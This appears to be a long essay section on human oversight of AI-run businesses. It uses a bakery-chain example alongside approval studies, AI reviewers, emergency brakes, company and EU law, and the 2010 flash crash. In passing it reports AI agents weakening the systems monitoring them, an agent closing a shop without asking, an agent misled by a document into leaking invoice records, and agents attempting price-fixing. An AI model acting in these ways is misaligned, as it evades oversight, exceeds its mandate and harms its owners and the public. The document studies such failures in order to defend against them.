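A mandate can also go out of date. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) calls language models "plot extenders", which carry on with a given plan but can't recognise that it has stopped making sense. If so, a planner might go on supplying a hospital canteen that was about to close. This is a philosophical argument about what models can do in principle, and it would be hard to test. The opposite failure is also possible, as with the agent that shut the shop on Mill Street without asking. In either case,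 it would help if the owner listed events after which the planner must stop and ask, such as a shop closing for more than a week, but she can list only the events she thinks of.

### Approvals, separate duties and records

A request for approval can look harmless if it shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A document misleads the agent into filling the file with full invoice records, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong. An owner who approves a new oven could make a similar mistake if the request doesn't mention that the oven takes only tins.

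Separation of duties means that no single person or program can carry a transaction from start to finish. In the bakery chain, the planner could propose a new mill, a human buyer could decide whether to add it to the list of suppliers, and the accounts software could pay only mills on the list. This works only if the buyer checks the mill independently. If she relies on the planner's description, she may repeat its mistake.

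The owner can check the planner's reports against independent records, such as bank statements, the mill's invoices and the shops' till records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, which is a good reason to keep the records and the off switch outside the planner's control. Even accurate records have gaps, such as the sales lost to empty shelves.

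### Thirty thousand decisions an hour

Suppose the planner makes 500 changes a minute to recipes, orders and delivery times across the chain, or 30,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each change can check 30 an hour, so ten reviewers can check 300, or 1 per cent. Checking every change would take 1,000 reviewers.

Reviewers couldn't solve the problem by working faster. To keep up, ten reviewers could spend only 1.2 seconds on each change. In a user study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on what reviewers saw. At those speeds, ten people could check between 3 and 7 per cent of the changes.

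The owner therefore has to move most of her attention from individual decisions to goals, limits and samples. She sets the goals and limits once, and software applies the limits to all 30,000 changes. The reviewers have 600 minutes between them each hour. If ten changes exceed a limit and each needs half an hour of review, those take 300 minutes. In the other 300 minutes, the reviewers can check 150 ordinary changes picked at random, at two minutes each.

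Random samples are good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones. The figures below assume that reviewers spend all their time on a random sample of 300 changes an hour:

| Faulty changes in an hour | Chance of finding at least one if reviewers recognise every fault | Chance if they recognise 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 74% |
| 30 | 26% | 13% |
| 1 | 1% | About 0.5% |

Reviewers will usually find a persistent fault eventually. If the planner makes 30 faulty changes an hour and reviewers never miss a fault in the changes they check, the chance of finding one within ten hours is about 95 per cent. By then the planner has made 300 faulty changes, and the shops may already have baked the bread. A single disastrous decision will almost certainly go unreviewed, so the owner needs a limit or an approval rule to catch it.

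When people stop looking at individual decisions, they also lose the chance to notice patterns across them. A manager who approved every order might notice that a village shop was getting less bread each week, even if nobody had asked her to watch for that, but a reviewer who sees one change from that shop and the next from another town probably wouldn't. Each change could also meet the planner's targets even if those targets were wrong. Reviewers who checked only for waste would have approved all of Mona's pastry cuts.

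### How well people catch mistakes

People would still handle the samples and the largest decisions, but recent experiments suggest that they miss many errors. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
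|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Neither of those displays did better than the other on problems that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and a complicated production plan could well have such problems.

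Permission rules that people write themselves don't necessarily protect them better than having them approve each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. Another group, who first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, blocked only about 40 per cent.

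The main reason is that the second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan counted anything beyond the task as overreach, so some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For example, all 31 people in this group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But unlike a firm "never", a mandate that mostly tells the AI to ask first depends on the owner's judgement at the moment of approval.

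Reviewers can also be busy and confident and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent whose code sometimes passed the basic tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

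They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 cases, but in only 35 did a targeted check produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. An obvious failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

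Evidence suggests that people become less watchful when a system performs well. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described stepping back as their confidence in an agent grew. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. A good AI planner would make many more than ten correct decisions in a row, which could make its reviewers less watchful too.

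Explanations have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested different ways of showing an agent's work, with 12 people in each of three studies. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They spotted 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between displays. An improved design helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. When a planner requests approval for a new mill, it should probably list its assumptions, such as a flour price that holds for a year, as well as its steps.

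Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes as a weakness of the whole field. An owner who knows her bakery might do better than a volunteer, and a tired employee on her two-hundredth approval might do worse. Reports from real use suggest that some people give up on approvals altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. These are all reports of failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

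### Checking the planner with another AI

An AI reviewer could look at all 30,000 changes, but it might not read them very thoroughly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two AI models on research papers containing 145 planted errors, and they found only 12 per cent. A one-sentence instruction to verify the paper raised this to 22 per cent. Both models are well behind today's best, so the effect of the instruction is more informative than the detection rates.

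A more lasting problem is that a planner and a reviewer built on the same model share blind spots, because both learned from the same data in the same way. This probably affected the AI chief executive that approved most of its shopkeeper's requests.

Suppose 300 of the hour's 30,000 changes are wrong, and an AI reviewer misses a random tenth of the errors it is capable of recognising. These are the errors that would get through:

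| Reviewer's blind spots | One reviewer | Two copies of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None in common with the planner | 30 | 3 |
| The same as the planner's for half the errors | 165 | About 152 |

A second copy is very useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second, because both copies miss the same 150 errors.

Having a different model review an AI's work should help, but perhaps less than we would hope. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

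Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Answering multiple-choice questions is different from planning a bakery's production, but the pattern suggests that shared blind spots won't necessarily disappear as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same cases.

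The best use of an AI reviewer may be to choose which changes people check. But if it fills all 300 places with changes it finds suspicious, people will never see the errors it can't recognise. The owner could reserve 100 places an hour for changes picked at random. Over ten hours, those 1,000 changes would include about five of the errors that both AI systems miss, which is enough to show that a blind spot exists if the human reviewers recognise them.

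### Microsoft's code and its chief executive's warning

Microsoft has proposed controlling AI both through how it trains models and through the systems around them. On 14 September 2026, its AI division published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (The Indian Express) reports that the code requires Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. Any violation counts as a failure, so a planner that met its bread target by breaking a spending limit would have failed.

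The code also requires a model to leave a task undone if finishing it would break the principles. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* reports that Microsoft says it will accept less capable or less autonomous AI for the sake of safety. The company asked for public comments on the code and plans to use it to guide its models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they will follow it.

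Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a different argument in October, writing that companies should treat AI models as "insider risks", like trusted employees with access to important systems. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reason, that any capable insider can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. He wanted companies to contain a model from the start instead of relying on its developer's assurances.

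Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a transaction but can't approve or execute it. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* lists his other proposals, including tamper-proof records, independent audits, more than one model for critical decisions, and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task.

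The two approaches are compatible, but Nadella's is the safer starting point for an owner. She can test whether her accounts software blocks a payment, but she can't inspect a model's training to find out whether it will accept shutdown. However, his approach mainly controls what the planner can do, and gives her little help in deciding whether a permitted plan is good.

### Stopping a system that others depend on

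An emergency brake is useful only if the owner can afford to pull it. Suppose she suspects a fault that would cost the chain $1 million, and that stopping the planner now would prevent the whole loss. Stopping is worthwhile if

probability that the fault is real × $1 million > cost of stopping

In the first month, staff can still place orders by telephone, and stopping costs $50,000 in lost sales. She should stop if she thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the fault is real. Five years later, the mill plans its deliveries from the AI's forecasts, and the hospital has closed its own kitchen and relies on the chain for all its bread. Stopping would now break contracts and lose customers, costing $600,000. She should then wait until she is more than 60 per cent sure, so most warnings no longer justify using the switch, even though it still works.

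Better fallback arrangements lower that threshold. If they cut the cost of stopping to $100,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough again. Ten people hired to take over the planner's job couldn't keep up, so the chain needs a simpler way of running that requires about a hundredth as many decisions. It could repeat the last plan that worked, bake five kinds of bread instead of forty and deliver at fixed times.

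That simpler plan would require the chain to keep a few days' flour in reserve and to store copies of its recipes, contracts and suppliers' telephone numbers outside the planner's system. The chain should also be able to stop one part at a time, for example by blocking new contracts while the ovens finish the night's bread. Otherwise a sudden stop could leave it with dough in the mixers and no deliveries booked. A second AI from another developer could take over more of the work, though it might repeat the fault if both AIs share the weakness that caused it.

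Staff also need to know how to run the simpler plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating supervisors and maintaining their practical skills, which long use of automation can erode. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how quickly skills would erode with AI agents.

A bakery chain could test whether it can manage without its AI planner by running one shop without it for a day each month. If the shop makes 80 per cent of its usual bread in January but only 50 per cent in December, the owner learns before an emergency that the fallback is getting worse. These tests, spare flour and trained staff all cost money. A rival that does without them can sell bread more cheaply until something goes wrong, unless the law or an insurer requires both firms to be able to shut down their planners.

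## Ownership, law and government as outside checks

An AI-run firm also faces outside checks, most of which existed before AI. Its shareholders can replace the board, courts can award damages against it, and governments can tax, forbid and buy.

Some of these checks let people change a firm's goals, while others only limit the harm it does. A law against dangerous ovens leaves an AI planner free to stop baking bread, but a government can change the plan by taxing the alternatives to bread. People need the power to change goals to control the economy, and most of the law written about AI so far only limits harm.

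### What shareholders can still do

Shareholders have the same rights whether a person or an AI manages the company. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, shareholders elect the directors, and a majority can usually remove a director without giving a reason. A simple majority can do the same in the United Kingdom.

Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business, so shareholders generally can't order it to make a particular product. Under the UK's standard rules for private companies, shareholders can direct the board to take a particular step with three-quarters of the votes. The same majority can close a British company, while closing a Delaware company normally requires approval from both the board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares.

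The owners of an AI-run chain can change its production goals, usually by electing directors who will rewrite the AI's mandate. But an annual vote is a slow way to steer a planner that makes 30,000 changes an hour, or about 260 million a year. Most shareholders also have much less information than the board, which may have much less than the planner.

Company law often requires human directors. In Delaware every director must be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company or a program. British companies need at least one such director, and the management board of a German stock corporation must consist entirely of them. These rules keep AI off the board, but the board can still approve whatever the AI proposes. British directors have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement, so a director who approved every plan unread could in principle face a claim, though shareholders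 who are earning good profits have little reason to bring one.

### How a company could end up without a human owner

Many people own shares only through a pension or investment fund, and the fund's manager votes on their behalf. If the manager leaves the voting to an AI, an AI chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise another AI. The savers still own the shares and could move their money, but they would first have to find out that an AI was voting for them.

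Companies can also own one another. If four companies each bought a third of the shares in each of the other three, no person would hold shares in any of them. This would not require theft, because the human shareholders could sell at a good price. Delaware stops a subsidiary from voting its shares in its own parent, and British law mostly stops it from holding them, but companies that own one another without any holding a majority might fall outside both rules.

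Some companies belong to a foundation, which has no owners. A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, for example. Human trustees run such foundations under a charter, so people remain in charge as long as the trustees exercise their own judgement.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for a program to control a company that has no members. A person sets up an American limited liability company, writes an agreement that commits it to follow the program's decisions, and then leaves it with no members. Other scholars doubt that this would work, partly because many state laws dissolve a company that has no members for a set period, typically 90 days.

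Governments could close most of these gaps by requiring every company to trace its votes back to people. Existing registers don't go that far. British companies must report anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes, but a company with no such person can lawfully report that it has none.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and answer for harm in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and several American states want to prevent AI systems from becoming them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists at least nine states that had introduced or passed such laws by June 2026. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four laws in force, including one in Tennessee that the Regulatory Review lists as pending. The two counts may date from different months.

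| State | Status | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, objects or parts of the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | No personhood for AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Similar to Idaho's, and also names land, weather, plants and atmospheric gases |
| Tennessee | Law or pending, depending on the source | No personhood for AI |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 | No personhood for AI |
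| Ohio | Bill | AI is "nonsentient" and cannot obtain personhood |
| Missouri | Bills | No personhood, property or company office for AI |

The details of the Idaho and Utah laws come from *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article. The Ohio wording comes from the introduced version of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*.

Missouri's bills bear most directly on who may run a company. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company and void any such appointment. It would also deny AI systems recognition as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts. A companion bill, SB 859, has the same clause on company office. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reports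 that a Senate committee heard SB 859 in March and that the bill also declares AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability.

These terms would probably change little in practice. Suppose Andon Labs had opened its AI-run gift shop in Missouri. Luna, the AI manager, would have owned nothing, because the company held the lease and the bank account. A court might decide that Luna's position was a "similar role", which would make the appointment void. The company could then name a person as manager and let the software keep choosing what to sell, because the bill bans an AI from holding the title but would not clearly stop a human manager from accepting its every suggestion.

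The best argument for these laws is that they keep companies responsible for their AI systems. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, lawmakers and legal experts fear that companies could use AI personhood to avoid paying for what their systems do. A company could blame an AI "employee" that has no money. A ban on AI owning property also prevents AI-owned capital from slowly outgrowing human capital, at least as long as AI systems would have to hold it in their own names. It wouldn't stop a company without a human owner from accumulating capital, since the company is already a legal person.

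The Regulatory Review's article calls the laws premature and too categorical, and points out that Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Some scholars think a limited legal personhood, like a company's, could make AI agents safer, because an agent with its own assets would have something to lose if a court fined it. Others reply that this status would let AI systems gather wealth and power lawfully.

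Another objection in The Regulatory Review's article is that each law settles the question permanently. This overstates the problem, since a legislature can repeal its own laws. A better objection is that the bills combine rules about property and company office with a declaration about AI consciousness. A state can bar AI from owning property or holding company office without declaring whether it is conscious, and the declaration does nothing to make a company liable for its mistakes.

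### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American bills because it requires that people be able to intervene. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse any output and stop the system in a safe state.

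Those powers over an AI production planner would be useful, but they don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in preparation by national authorities. Comparable requirements for machinery are due separately, in the machinery rules, by August 2028.

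A type of system on sale before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption will matter less if regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

Most ordinary production planning will fall outside the duty even then. Deciding what to make isn't on the list of sensitive uses, which covers areas such as policing, education, employment and critical infrastructure. In regulated products and infrastructure, the duty depends largely on whether the AI is a "safety component". The July regulation limits a safety function to preventing or reducing risks to health, safety or property, and expressly excludes optimising performance and automating work.

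An optimiser can still count as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which are not binding, give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if a fault could start a fire or release carbon monoxide. A program that schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a high bill. Under the guidelines, purely financial loss doesn't count as danger.

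Planning how people work is different, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain. These examples show roughly where the draft draws the line:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Giving the best shifts to workers with the best punctuality and ratings | Yes |
| Assigning work by availability, distance or a forklift permit | Generally no |
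| Choosing the time of a lunch break within a shift | No |
| Forecasting demand on an electricity grid | No |
| Forecasting short-term imbalances on the grid | No |

In the last example, the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could mislead companies, disturb the grid and cause failures in the electricity supply. It still leaves the system out, because the link between the forecast and the harm is indirect. Mistakes in production planning usually cause harm indirectly too, through other firms that act on them.

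If an AI like Luna ran a shop in Europe, ranking job applicants and advising on whom to dismiss would be high-risk uses, but deciding to stock candles wouldn't be. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft treats linked AI agents as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and that adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the high-risk label. A planner that both chose the products and assigned shifts by punctuality might therefore count as one high-risk system and need a human overseer who could reverse its decisions.

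That overseer could keep the bakery making rye bread, but would have no duty to. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bakery that stops serving its neighbours may threaten none of these. Article 14 also guarantees only that people can intervene. In experiments on AI approvals, people who had that power often approved unsafe requests.

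### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading has relied on fast, automated decisions for decades, so its safeguards have been used more than any written for AI. Many of them were introduced after the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American trading in futures and shares respectively.

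Share indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent that day, amid worry about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

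The rule treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. Its target was 3,600 contracts if 40,000 had changed hands in the last minute, and 7,200 if the same few traders pushed that volume up to 80,000.

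The $4.1 billion sale took 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. A sale of that size would normally have taken about five hours. The indices fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and CNNMoney (2010) reports that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. But firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn from many individual shares. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The Dow closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

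In 2015 American authorities complicated the official account by charging a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. But nobody has suggested that the selling program deviated from its instructions. Those instructions gave it a badly chosen derived target, and the program was far simpler than any modern AI.

### Pauses, limits and kill functions

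A circuit breaker stops trading automatically after a large price change, which gives people time to find out what is happening. The American market already had one in 2010, but the fall didn't reach its lowest threshold of 10 per cent. Now a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands based on their prices over the previous five minutes. If a share's price gets stuck at the edge of its band, trading in it pauses.

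Pre-trade limits check each order before it reaches the market. An American rule from 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed a set credit limit or seem to have a mistaken price or size. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose program sends the orders. Despite the rule, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes in August 2012, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Regulators later fined it for lacking adequate controls, which shows that someone must also check that firms have the limits the law requires.

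A kill function cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The European Union requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have one. Trading venues must have one too, so that an exchange can cut off a firm that fails to stop its own software.

### What carries over to factories

The most useful lesson for production is to put limits outside the system they restrict. A broker's checks and an exchange's pause are outside the trading program, so they work even when the program is wrong about everything. Suppliers could do something similar. Suppose 1,000 bakeries each normally order 5 tonnes of flour a week, and the mills can deliver 6,000 tonnes a week. One delivery arrives late, the bakeries' AI planners all predict a shortage, and each doubles its order, bringing the total to 10,000 tonnes. If the mills automatically capped every customer at 120 per cent of its usual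 order, they would sell the 6,000 tonnes they can deliver, and people would have a week to find out whether the shortage was real.

Other features of trading are harder to copy. Share orders pass through a limited number of exchanges, which can halt everyone at once, while a bakery's orders go straight to dozens of suppliers. Payment networks and ports are the closest equivalents to exchanges. Exchanges could also cancel 20,000 bad trades after the crash, but a bakery can't recover the flour from bread it has already baked. And pausing a market for five seconds does little harm, whereas a glass furnace has to stay hot for years and may be ruined if it cools suddenly.

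A circuit breaker also needs a normal level to compare with. A share has a price from five minutes ago, but a new kind of bread has no past sales, so an automatic limit could easily block a product that would have sold well. Gradual changes can also escape the limit, because a planner that cuts bread production slightly each week will never trigger an alarm that responds only to sudden jumps.

Even if all these safeguards worked perfectly in factories, they would only limit harm. The 2010 trading pause gave traders time to reconsider, and then they resumed trading for the same reasons as before.

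### Liability and competition law

Liability gives a firm a reason to check its AI, but a company's owners normally risk only the money they put in. Suppose an AI-run company has $100,000, and its planner finds a scheme that earns $30,000 but has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage. The average damage is $100,000, so the scheme does society more harm than good. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own average loss is at most $10,000, and the scheme looks profitable to the company.

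Compulsory insurance would fix this. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 million would charge at least $100,000, and the planner would drop the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues want legal constraints on AI agents that follow the spirit of existing law, and insurance would fit that approach, since many countries already require drivers to carry it. Liability still wouldn't help a town that loses its last bakery, because closing an unprofitable shop isn't a legal wrong.

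Competition law affects production goals indirectly. By blocking mergers, it can stop one company from owning every mill and every bakery, so customers can buy elsewhere and flour still has a market price. It also bans price-fixing, which the AI agents in the vending simulation attempted. Those agents emailed one another, and the emails could help a prosecutor because American and European law generally require some form of agreement or coordination. AI systems that kept prices high merely by watching one another might therefore escape liability.

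Ten firms that all rent the same AI model could also satisfy a competition authority, even though the model's blind spots would affect all their products. Competition is also one reason firms delegate decisions to AI. An agreement among rivals to keep human managers or to slow down might break competition law unless a government allowed it.

### Taxes and public ownership

Taxes can change production goals directly, and a government can use them without understanding the plan. In the miniature economy of bread and chips, prices of 10 for a batch of chips and 4 for a batch of bread led to a plan with no bread. Suppose the government taxes chips at 3 a batch, so the producer keeps 7. The best plan is then 40 batches of bread and 20 of chips, and the tax raises 60. A subsidy of 1.5 on each batch of bread would lead to the same plan and cost the government 60.

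The government has to set the tax at the right level, though. A tax of 1.9 would leave the producer with 8.1 per batch and wouldn't change the plan, while a tax of 2.1 would bring bread back into it. The government could find the right level by trial and error, as Lange's planning board did with the price of steel, and an AI-run firm would probably respond faster than a human manager.

Transfers let people influence production through what they buy. A plan that follows spending will leave out people who have lost their wages, and giving them money makes their wishes count again. They could then change what firms produce without asking any official, but only for as long as the payments last.

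Public ownership gives a government the rights of a shareholder, and its control over a company depends on the size of its stake. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, which earns the country a great deal of money but gives it little control over any one company. The Norwegian state also owns about two-thirds of the energy company Equinor, enough to decide most shareholder votes. Income from a fund like Norway's could replace people's lost wages, but voters could choose what a firm makes only if their government held a stake like the one in Equinor.

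Ministers would also have the usual problem of owners who know less than their managers. And if the state owned most AI-run firms, the same few people would control both the government and the economy, so citizens who disliked the result would have no one else to appeal to. A more modest option is a "golden share", which lets a government veto a few named decisions, such as moving a factory abroad. The government could use it to block the closure of a bakery, but not to make a firm open a new one.

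### The proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues propose a mixture of limits on AI and new powers for people:

| Proposal | Would it let people change the goals? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Yes, if overseers may reject a plan because of what it produces | Somebody has to define "critical" |
| Limits on AI owning assets or taking part in markets | Not directly, but it helps keep human owners in place | Companies can hold the assets instead |
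| Progressive taxes on AI revenue, to support people and human work | Yes, through what people buy | The state has to stay willing to pay |
| Outputs that people can understand | Only together with a power to act | Easily understood plans may earn less |
| Faster and more representative democratic decisions | Yes | Firms have to obey the result |
| Markets for bets on what a policy would achieve | No, but they could help people choose | Few people may bet on small decisions |

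The paper acknowledges that the limits are weak. Each one gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value a limit gives up, the more firms gain by getting around it. The paper concludes that limits on AI's influence will probably serve mostly as stopgaps. That is a fair judgement, though a stopgap that kept human owners in place for twenty years would leave time to build something better. Faster democratic decision-making would be a more lasting check, but the paper explains much less about how to achieve it.

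### When the government needs the firms

All the checks that can change goals on a national scale depend on a government able and willing to use them. If wages shrank to 1 per cent of output, taxes on wages would raise almost nothing, and the government would have to rely on taxes from AI-run firms. If one of those firms paid 30 per cent of all tax and its managers threatened to move it abroad, a minister who wanted it to reopen village bakeries would be in a weak position.

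A government that depends on a firm still has leverage over it, because the firm needs land, electricity, courts and permission to sell. That leverage is greater over a steel mill, which can't leave, than over a software company. It is also greater over twenty medium-sized taxpayers than over one very large one, which is another reason to enforce competition law.

Dependence on AI for advice could be harder to notice. A ministry might use an AI system to estimate the effect of a bread subsidy, and the firms' planners might run on the same model. If the model undervalues village bakeries, the ministry's system and the firms' planners will both recommend closing them, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The ministry could use a different developer's model and keep some human economists, although different models share many errors. It could also try the subsidy in one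 region and measure the effect on bread supply.

Production can still move abroad to escape regulation. A human-oversight rule that adds 10 cents to the cost of a loaf won't drive bread-making abroad if importing a loaf costs 50 cents. The same kind of rule might drive out a chip factory if it added $10 to the cost of a chip that can be shipped for $1. Fear of losing ground to other countries could also discourage governments from making rules at all. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

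Governments can reduce this problem by regulating what firms sell in a country, wherever they make it. The AI Act covers foreign developers that sell AI systems in the EU, and the EU puts a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement so that foreign producers don't gain from looser climate rules. A similar charge could apply to goods from firms without human oversight, if inspectors could identify those firms. It would protect producers that follow the oversight rule in their home market, but not when they export to countries without the rule.

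Company law is particularly easy to avoid by registering elsewhere. In the United States, the state where a company is registered generally sets the rules for its directors. If Missouri bans AI managers and a neighbouring state allows them, a firm may be able to register there and keep its shop, its customers and its AI where they are.

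## Whether people should hand over the choice of ends

People could keep every legal power to change an AI planner's goals and still decide to let the AI choose them. Some people think this would be the right decision. Their case has three premises:

1. Judgement: advanced AI would judge the consequences of economic choices better than people do.
2. Benefit: if AI used this judgement to choose what the economy is for, people would have better lives.
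3. Authority: better lives are enough to justify giving AI the final say.

Supporters of handing control to AI often compare the economy to a car. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, they argue that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Likewise, they argue, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

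### Predicting results and ranking them

The premise about judgement is plausible for predictions, but driving a car is a poor analogy for choosing ends. We can compare drivers by counting crashes because nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better, and the passenger still chooses where to go. In the miniature economy of bread and chips, an AI could predict everything that would follow from raising the weight on chips from 5 to 10, including the end of baking. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much bread matters, and there is no agreed measure, like the number of crashes, to settle that.

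AI might become better than us at choosing ends. Some people do it better than others because they notice whom a plan leaves out or apply the same standard to themselves as to strangers. An AI might do this more consistently than any parliament. But if it ranked ends differently from us, it would be hard to tell whether it understood something we had missed or was wrong.

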